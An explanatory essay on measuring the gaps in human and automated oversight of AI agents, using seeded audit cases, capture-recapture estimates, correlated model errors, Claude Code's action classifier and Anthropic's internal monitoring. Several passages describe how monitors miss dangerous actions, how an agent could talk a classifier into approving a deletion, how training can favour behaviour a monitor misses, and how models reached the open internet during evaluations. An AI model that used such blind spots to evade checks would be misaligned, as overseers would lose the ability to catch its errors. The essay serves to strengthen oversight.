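1. The shop mixes 50 seeded cases into the audit sample, with the payment system disconnected for those cases.
2. Auditors review everything without knowing which cases are seeded.
3. They recognise 30 of the 50, so the shop estimates $q$ at 60 per cent.
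4. They also find six real problem cases among 10,000 unflagged cases.
5. The shop divides six by 0.6 and estimates that the sample contained ten, which implies 98 among all 98,000 unflagged cases.

Without the seeded cases, the shop would have estimated 59. The correction is uncertain, because recognising 30 of the 50 seeded cases is consistent with a true recognition rate of about 45 to 74 per cent. The 50 extra reviews cost only £250. The shop should test the review queue separately, because people who see a problem in every fifth case may recognise a larger share of them.

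Seeded cases can also help reviewers recognise problems by making them less rare. Adding 50 seeded cases to an audit of 1,000 raises the share of problem cases from about 0.1 to about 5 per cent. Becker and colleagues tested this idea on students who searched for letters. In one experiment, students looked for a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10 per cent of displays, and the researchers added displays that always contained one of the two. When four out of five added displays contained the same letter, students' detection of that letter in the ordinary displays rose from 70.5 to 78.9 per cent. Their detection of the other letter rose from 66.9 to 69.9 per cent, which could be chance. In another experiment, where all the added displays contained the same letter, students got no better at finding the other.

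Eye tracking suggested why, since it showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they met most often in the extra displays. An auditor who keeps meeting seeded cases with stolen order numbers may likewise learn to check order numbers without getting better at noticing a wrong coat. The shop should therefore seed many kinds of problems, including rare ones. Students did not need to be told the answer after each extra display, but those who were told did better overall.

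Other evidence makes the benefit look less certain. A guide from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, warns that it may not yet be possible to make projected threats realistic enough to convince screeners that real ones are more common. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over double screening, in which two people examine each image. But double screening would double the shop's review costs. Seeded cases are easier to justify for measuring recognition than for improving it.

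Seeded cases, which are known problem cases planted in the sample to test auditors, give a misleading measure of how many problems auditors catch if they are easier to recognise than real ones. The shop can most easily reuse the problem cases that the agent flagged last month, but the ones it missed are probably subtler. Suppose auditors recognise 90 per cent of the seeded cases and only 40 per cent of the real ones. In a sample of 10,000 drawn from 100,000 cases, they find four of the ten real problem cases. The shop divides four by 0.9, scales up the result, and estimates that the agent missed about 44 in all, less than half the true number.

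Anthropic's study suggests that this worry is realistic. Testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked (15 per cent), but only six of the 116 that it allowed (5 per cent), so they were more likely to miss the commands that the classifier had also missed. A test seeded only with commands the classifier had blocked would have made human review look slightly better than it was overall. It would also have made review look nearly three times as good as it was on the commands the classifier allowed, where human help was most needed.

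Better test cases come from real problems that the agent missed and someone else found, through a customer's bank, a warehouse count or an earlier audit. The shop can change the names and dates, but has to do so consistently. If a customer in a test case has no earlier orders, or the parcel number does not exist in the courier's system, auditors will learn to recognise test cases by these inconsistencies instead of finding the problem itself.

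### Handovers at Alibaba

Even a reviewer who recognises a problem may get the case too late to fix it. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on this at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 647 customer-service workers either to handle all their chats themselves or to supervise an AI agent that took on the simpler, standardised ones. The supervisors could watch the agent's chats and take over at any time. A monitor also handed them a chat when it detected trouble.

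Across all the standardised chats, ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale when workers had the agent, with no clear change in how often customers came back about the same issue within seven days. Wang and colleagues then grouped the 11,069 chats that the agent started according to what happened next, and matched each one to a similar chat that a person handled from the start. The table gives the differences. The paper treats its chat-length results as percentages, but they are differences in logarithms, so the table converts them to percentages.

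| | Share of the agent's chats | Chat length | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor found an issue beyond the agent's ability | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Monitor found a frustrated customer | 9% | 50% longer | Up 6 points | Down 0.93 |
| Worker took over unprompted | 12% | 10% longer | Down 3 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
| Nobody took over | 35% | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

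People could rescue a chat when the agent had simply reached the limit of its ability, but this took longer than handling the chat from the start. They did much worse when the monitor had detected frustration, which typically happened later in the chat. Wang and colleagues conclude that late handovers are harder to repair, partly because workers try less hard once a chat seems beyond saving.

The order of the results is convincing, but the explanation for it is less certain. Alibaba did not assign handovers at random. The monitor flagged these customers because they were frustrated, and the customers in the matched chats may not have been, so some of the fall in ratings would probably have occurred no matter when a person stepped in. The evidence on workers' effort is mixed. Workers contributed 43 per cent of the exchanges in these chats, compared with 65 per cent after a technical handover,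 but a late handover automatically lowers that share because the agent has already handled more of the chat. The number of exchanges after the handover was almost the same, at 5.1 and 5.5, but workers sent fewer messages, 8.9 compared with 10.0, and took less initiative in looking for information and offering solutions.

Pay may have contributed. Alibaba paid workers per chat, and the paper mentions a quality bonus only for chats the agent did not handle. A reviewer at the shop who earns the same for a two-minute approval as for an hour spent investigating a fraud has a similar reason to approve.

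The chats in which workers stepped in unprompted are the most instructive for exception-based review. These takeovers made up about one in five of the total, came earlier than those prompted by the monitor's frustration alerts, and had better outcomes. They were possible because supervisors could see the agent's ordinary work, which people who review only flagged cases cannot. The chats in the last row of the table are also a concern for operators, because customers gave much lower ratings and no alarm had gone off. Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings to the agent's style of communication, since these customers did not come back more often.

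The experiment used an AI system from 2024. Newer agents may frustrate fewer people, which would make handovers rarer but no easier for the person who receives them.

### Automation bias and the EU AI Act

A reviewer at the shop usually sees the agent's recommendation along with the case. This can lead to automation bias, in which people tend to accept what an automated system proposes even when they have evidence that it is wrong. The low-prevalence effect, in which people overlook a problem because they do not expect to find one, can lead to the same mistaken approval but needs a different remedy. The shop could tell the two apart by giving some reviewers a seeded case with the agent's recommendation and others the same case without it. If the second group recognises more problems, reviewers should reach a provisional decision before they see the agent's recommendation. If both groups do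 equally badly, hiding the recommendation will not help.

European law now names automation bias explicitly. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
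- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires at least two people to separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for certain police and border uses.

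The lender's agent would count as high-risk because the Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but the shop's refund agent normally would not. Under Article 14, a lender that reviews only flagged applications has to consider whether its staff can detect anomalies in the rest. The article allows oversight to vary with the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, and it does not forbid exception-based review.

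It also doesn't set a minimum for how many problems an overseer must recognise. A lender could train its staff about automation bias, give them a button to reverse any decision and still have reviewers who approve 86 per cent of the dangerous cases they see, as Anthropic's testers did. Making reviewers aware of the bias is a weak safeguard if nobody measures the effect. Seeding the queue with applications that have known problems would give the lender a recognition rate to show an inspector, alongside its training records.

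The lender has more time to prepare. The high-risk rules for uses such as credit assessment were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit assessment and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

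## What independent checks add to the agent's own flags

So far the reviewer has seen only the cases the agent flagged, and even a reviewer who recognises every problem can't act on the rest. The shop could add a monitor that reads all 100,000 cases and raises its own flags. If the monitor finds 300 of the 500 problem cases, its value depends mainly on how many of those 300 the agent had already flagged.

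If the monitor's misses are independent of the agent's, it finds 60 per cent of the problem cases the agent flagged and 60 per cent of those the agent missed, or 240 cases the shop already knew about and 60 new ones. But if the monitor tends to miss the same kinds of case as the agent, 285 of its 300 finds might already be in the queue, leaving 15 new ones.

| Problem cases found by | Unrelated misses | Shared misses |
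|---|---|---|
| Both | 240 | 285 |
| The agent only | 160 | 115 |
| The monitor only | 60 | 15 |
| Neither | 40 | 85 |
| Total | 500 | 500 |

If the monitor sends reviewers 1,000 cases that the agent did not flag, the reviews cost £5,000 a month. Finding 60 more problem cases saves £6,000, so the shop gains £1,000. Finding only 15 saves £1,500, so the shop loses £3,500. A monitor that found only the 100 problem cases the agent missed would be worth more than either, even though its own sensitivity would be 20 per cent.

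### Estimating the total from two sources

A second source of flags also lets the shop estimate how many problem cases there are in total, which it could not do from the agent's flags alone. Ecologists count the fish in a lake in a similar way. They net some fish, mark them and put them back, then net some more and see what share of the second catch has marks. The method is called capture-recapture, and at the shop it works like this:

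1. Reviewers confirm 400 problem cases among the agent's flags and 300 among the monitor's.
2. They find that 240 cases are on both lists.
3. The agent therefore found 240 of the monitor's 300 cases, or 80 per cent.
4. If the monitor's 300 are typical of all problem cases, the agent found about 80 per cent of the total.
5. Since 400 is 80 per cent of 500, the shop estimates that there were 500.

In general, if the sources find $n_1$ and $n_2$ problem cases and have $m$ in common, the estimated total is

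$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{400 \times 300}{240} = 500.$$

The two lists contain 460 different cases, so about 40 are missing from both. The 95 per cent margin of error is roughly ±18 cases, which puts the agent's flag sensitivity between 77 and 83 per cent. A random audit of 10,000 unflagged cases cost £50,000 and gave a much wider range.

That precision depends on several conditions. Both sources must have examined the same cases, so a monitor installed halfway through the month would not qualify. Reviewers must also recognise the problems they see. If they recognise a random half of them, the three counts fall to 200, 150 and 120, and the estimated total to 250.

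The fourth step is where the method usually goes wrong, because the monitor's finds may not be typical. With 285 cases in common, the estimate is

$$\frac{400 \times 300}{285} \approx 421.$$

The shop would know of 415 problem cases and think only six remained, when there were 85, leaving 79 unaccounted for.

Problem cases could be missing from the estimate because nothing in the record reveals them. Suppose 79 thieves used stolen order numbers so convincingly that neither the agent nor the monitor could catch them. Of the other 421 problem cases, the agent finds 95 per cent and the monitor 71 per cent, and their misses are unrelated. The two then have 285 cases in common, as above. Capture-recapture correctly counts the 421 cases that the two sources could find, but it cannot count cases that neither could find.

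The wrong estimate also looks more precise than the right one. Its margin of error is only about six cases, because the margin shrinks as the two lists overlap more.

A more general formula allows for shared misses:

$$\text{found by neither} = \theta \times \frac{\text{agent only} \times \text{monitor only}}{\text{both}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is an odds ratio: the monitor's odds of finding a case the agent found, divided by its odds of finding one the agent missed. It equals 1 when the agent's misses and the monitor's are unrelated. With 115 cases found only by the agent, 15 only by the monitor and 285 by both, the formula gives six undiscovered cases if $\theta$ is 1, 30 if it is 5 and 85 if it is 14. $\theta$ can't be estimated from the two lists alone, so the shop has to assume a value or find other evidence.

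The estimate can also be too high. If the shop designs the monitor to look for what the agent tends to miss, it might find 90 of the agent's 100 misses and only 210 of the cases the agent flagged. The estimate would then be 571 problem cases, although the agent and the monitor had together missed only ten. The monitor that is best at catching problems is therefore poor for estimating how many there are. A random audit has an advantage for counting because chance alone decides which cases the auditors see.

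### How often language models make the same mistakes

Many monitors are language models, like the agents they check, and research since 2025 suggests that such models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two related models from Meta's Llama family did so 97 per cent of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.87 per cent of the time, and they were both wrong on about 22 per cent of all questions. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between these two models, so buying the monitor from a different company does not guarantee different mistakes.

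More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. An operator that upgrades both its agent and its monitor should see fewer mistakes, but the two systems may share more of those that remain. The characteristics examined explained between 34 and 62 per cent of the variation in how far models' errors agreed, so an operator has to measure the overlap on its own cases rather than infer it from a product description.

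*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports similar results. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. The 87 per cent figure is better evidence of shared mistakes, because a vote can lose to the best model just by including weaker ones.

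At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but on questions with four options, 15 random guesses would include the right answer 98.7 per cent of the time. The paper therefore overstates the group's knowledge when it concludes that the group "knows" the answer but no vote can extract it.

Instead of relying on a vote, an operator with human reviewers can have a person decide whenever two models disagree. This misses cases where both models confidently give the same wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs of such errors between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and several Claude models on difficult science questions. The sample had only 46 questions, with only 12 that both models got wrong in one comparison, and the agreement on wrong answers there was not statistically significant. Some of the shared "errors" may also come from faults in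 the questions.

None of these percentages can go straight into the shop's table. They describe which wrong answer two models give when both are wrong, whereas the shop needs to know how often both miss a problem case. The only way to miss a case is to raise no flag. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a more suitable measure. It takes every pair of answers in which at least one model is wrong and calculates the share in which both give the same wrong answer. The equivalent in the shop's table is 40 out of 260 (15 per cent) when misses are unrelated, and 85 out of 215 (40 per cent) when they are shared.

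Exams also give every model the same question, while an operator can give its monitor different evidence. Better still, some of the checks need not involve a language model at all:

| Second source | A miss it could correct | A problem it would probably miss too |
|---|---|---|
| Another run of the same agent | A date misread in one run | A thief with a convincing story |
| A different model with the same record | A policy the agent misunderstood | A thief with a convincing story |
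| A warehouse count of returned goods | A refund for a coat that never arrived | A refund wrongly refused |
| A message to the account holder | A thief using somebody else's order | An overpayment the customer is happy to keep |

Sources of evidence that start out different can become more alike. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) summarises an analysis in which researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI warn about agents that write both code and the tests for it. If such an agent consistently misses a certain kind of problem, its tests come to miss it too. The code then passes, and an operator may mistake the result for independent evidence.

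Training can have the same effect. If it penalises an agent whenever a monitor flags its behaviour, the bad behaviour most likely to survive is the kind the monitor misses. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that the company added to higher-risk training environments and modified to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

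Anthropic has published a comparison that resembles the third step of capture-recapture. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that prompts Claude, after each response, to assess whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request. Like a confession, the assessment is made only on request. Claude states the kind of harm and whether it refused, assigns a priority for human review, and adds a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

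Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. This corresponds to the agent's 240 out of the monitor's 300. If the classifier's flags were all correct and the flagged conversations were typical of harmful ones, Claude would be catching about 78 per cent of all harmful conversations.

The conversations the classifier flagged are probably not typical of all harmful conversations. Claude caught 94 per cent of those the classifier gave high priority, compared with 78 per cent overall, so some harmful requests are easier to spot than others. If the classifier also finds those requests easier to spot, they will be overrepresented among the conversations it flags, and the 78 per cent figure will overstate the share of harmful conversations that Claude catches.

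Zhang and colleagues also report that since June the assessments have revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. The assessments therefore catch some misuse that the classifier misses, which makes them useful even though the classifier is stronger. But in these assessments Claude judges whether a user asked for something harmful. A refund agent would have to judge its own work, and the misunderstanding that caused a mistake can also keep the agent from noticing it.

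### The action classifier in Claude Code

Another way to keep the agent's misunderstandings out of a check is to limit what the monitor can read. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 examines risky actions before they happen. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because the agent might otherwise talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers describe the same danger for human reviewers, who, according to Help Net Security, tend to accept the stated intent when they read an agent's account of its code.

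Anthropic also removes the agent's tool results, such as file contents, from the classifier's input. When it put both these results and the explanations back, the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions. A version that saw only the actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

With this design, the classifier doesn't depend on the agent's account, but it also has less information than the agent. If a user says "cancel my job", for example, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job it is trying to delete or made it up.

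The check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons about the actions that the first has flagged, and the system blocks an action only if both object. Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

| | Benign actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

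Requiring both stages to object reduced needless blocks from about 850 to 40, but let more dangerous actions through. In the shop, a flag from either the agent or the monitor is enough to send a case to a person, so the shop catches more problems than it would if both had to flag, but also reviews more cases that have no problem.

The 17 per cent miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 overeager actions, of which the classifier missed about nine. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 8 to 30 per cent, so the classifier might miss anywhere from one overeager action in twelve to nearly one in three. The figure for benign actions is far more precise, with an interval of about 0.3 to 0.5 per cent.

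The way Anthropic collected the 52 actions adds a second uncertainty, which the interval does not include. The actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a person or system had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that went unnoticed, which the classifier may also be more likely to miss. Anthropic also used the set to tune the first stage and compare designs, so results on new cases could be worse. In the later study with paid testers, the classifier missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, but those commands were designed to be clearly dangerous.

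The misses that Anthropic examined also suggest that hiding the agent's explanations does not remove every shared error. In one example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the code's existing history. The classifier treated the vague request as permission, and presumably the agent had too. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

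Few blocked actions reach a person. The system normally tells the agent why it blocked the action, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. It stops and asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. An operator should still record individual blocks. If the monitor stops an action that the agent did not flag, and a reviewer agrees that it was dangerous, the operator has found a case that the agent should have flagged.

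### Monitoring of Anthropic's research agents

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out to show the public, among other things, how well the company oversees its own agents. The figures, as Raj reports them in *AI is now building AI*, are these:

- About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.
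- An online monitor examined every action before the agent carried it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000.
- Monitoring flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review.
- About 50 of these, the ones with the highest priority, went to people.

One flagged transcript in 2,000 therefore reached a person. At ten minutes each, 50 transcripts would take a little over eight hours to read. Reading all 100,000 would take nearly 17,000 hours a week, or about 480 full-time reviewers, so some automatic selection is unavoidable.

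Anthropic counted more than a billion decisions in August, which implies more than 21,000 blocks that month and about one case reaching a person for every 4.5 million decisions.

These proportions measure how much the monitors and reviewers did, but not how many problems they missed. A block rate of one in 47,000 could mean that the agents rarely do anything dangerous, or that the monitor rarely detects it when they do. Claude Code's classifier blocked one benign action in 250, a rate that would have produced four million blocks over a billion benign decisions. The internal monitor's rate may be lower because it counts many harmless steps that the Claude Code classifier never examines. But if it blocks less because it requires stronger evidence, it probably misses more dangerous actions.

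The figure of 50 cases a week is also hard to interpret. If Anthropic sends people the 50 most serious cases because they have time for 50, the figure would stay the same even if the number of problems doubled. In June, Help Net Security reported that people at Anthropic handled roughly 30 summaries a week. The rise to 50 could mean more problems, more agents or more reviewers, and the two figures may not count quite the same thing.

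Automatically selecting which of the monitor's flagged transcripts go to human reviewers adds a second stage at which problems can be missed. Anthropic could check this stage by having people read a random 300 of the flagged transcripts that automated review held back, which would take about 50 hours. If they found nothing wrong, the rule of three would put the problem rate below 1 per cent, or at most about 1,000 transcripts a week. Measuring what the monitor itself misses would require a separate sample of unflagged transcripts.

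A monitor can read every transcript and still miss most of the problems in them. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI monitors about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic, with a delay of about half an hour, but this coverage figure doesn't show how many problems the monitor catches. Anthropic's figures cover one platform, and Anthropic said on 31 August that it had extended its offline monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agent use, so some use may remain unmonitored. When a developer switches to a new model, the monitor may still apply rules written for the old one.

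Anthropic produced the published measurements itself. It plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data so they can monitor such figures, and the evaluators could then ask for the missing samples.

Once an operator knows what kind of problem to look for, it can search old records for it. Stan's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's search identified four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. The same outside partner had built all four, which nobody could have learned from a single transcript. This kind of search works well for internet access because a connection leaves a trace, but it would not find a refund paid to a thief, because the record looks the same as one for an honest customer.

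### Tax returns and independent records

Tax authorities and hospitals have compared people's self-reports with independent evidence. In 2011, Henrik Kleven and colleagues published *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. They selected half at random for a thorough audit and left the other half unaudited. Random selection avoided the bias that comes from checking only suspicious returns.

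In Denmark, employers, banks and other third parties report about 95 per cent of income directly to the tax authority. Auditors found that people had failed to declare only about 0.3 per cent of this income, compared with roughly 40 per cent of income for which the taxpayer was the only source of information. Overall evasion was just over 2 per cent because so little income was reported by the taxpayer alone.

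The next year, the researchers sent randomly chosen taxpayers letters threatening an audit. Both the letters and having been audited the year before raised the income people declared when no third party reported it. Neither had any effect on income that third parties reported, since people were already declaring almost all of it. An independent record therefore helps an authority catch false reports and also discourages people who know about it from making them.

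A second record explains only part of the gap between 0.3 and 40 per cent, because self-reported income often comes from running a business, where the amounts are less clear and cash is easier to hide. The auditors will have missed some hidden cash, so the true figure for self-reported income is probably above 40 per cent.

The shop's payment log already records the size of each refund independently of the agent, and a warehouse count could confirm some of the agent's reasons for paying. Unlike a taxpayer, a refund agent doesn't keep money from a false report or fear a fine. A warning that auditors are checking might still change its behaviour, but the shop would have to test this.

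### Hospital incident reports

Hospital studies are closer to the shop's problem, because staff often fail to report harm without meaning to hide it. David Classen and colleagues, in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured*, which also appeared in 2011, compared three ways of finding adverse events, meaning harm that patients suffer from medical care. They used the records of 795 patients at three large American hospitals:

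| Method | How it works | Adverse events found |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports | Staff report events to the hospital | 4 |
| Patient safety indicators | Software searches administrative data for signs of harm | 35 |
| Global Trigger Tool | Reviewers search patients' charts for clues, and a doctor confirms any harm | 354 |

A clue in a patient's chart might be a dose of an antidote, which suggests that the patient had received too much of a drug. The staff who wrote the charts could often have filed a report too. They recorded the antidote because the next nurse needed to know, whether or not anyone considered it an incident. Records that people keep for daily work can therefore reveal problems that a reporting system misses, even when the same people supply both.

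In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department published *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*. It covered patients on Medicare, the American insurance programme mainly for older people, who had left hospital in October 2008. Doctors had identified cases of harm from these patients' records, and investigators asked the hospitals for matching incident reports. The hospitals' reporting systems had captured about 14 per cent of the cases.

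Hospital administrators said that about three-fifths of all the events went unreported because staff did not think they should report them. Another quarter were events that staff usually reported but did not report this time. Most of the missing reports were therefore due to a narrow idea of what counted as an incident, which clearer instructions might correct. An agent makes a similar mistake if it notices the wrong coat but doesn't flag it because it thinks the difference is trivial.

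The reporting rates of about 1 and 14 per cent came from different hospitals and methods, and neither is a forecast for AI agents. Adverse events include harm that nobody could have prevented, so many are not problem cases in the shop's sense. Hospital staff also have to find time to fill in a form and may fear blame, while an agent can raise a flag in seconds. But hospital reports come from hundreds of people, and a nurse may report something that a surgeon overlooked. At the shop, the same model handles all 100,000 cases, so if it misses a kind of problem in one case, it may miss it in all the others.
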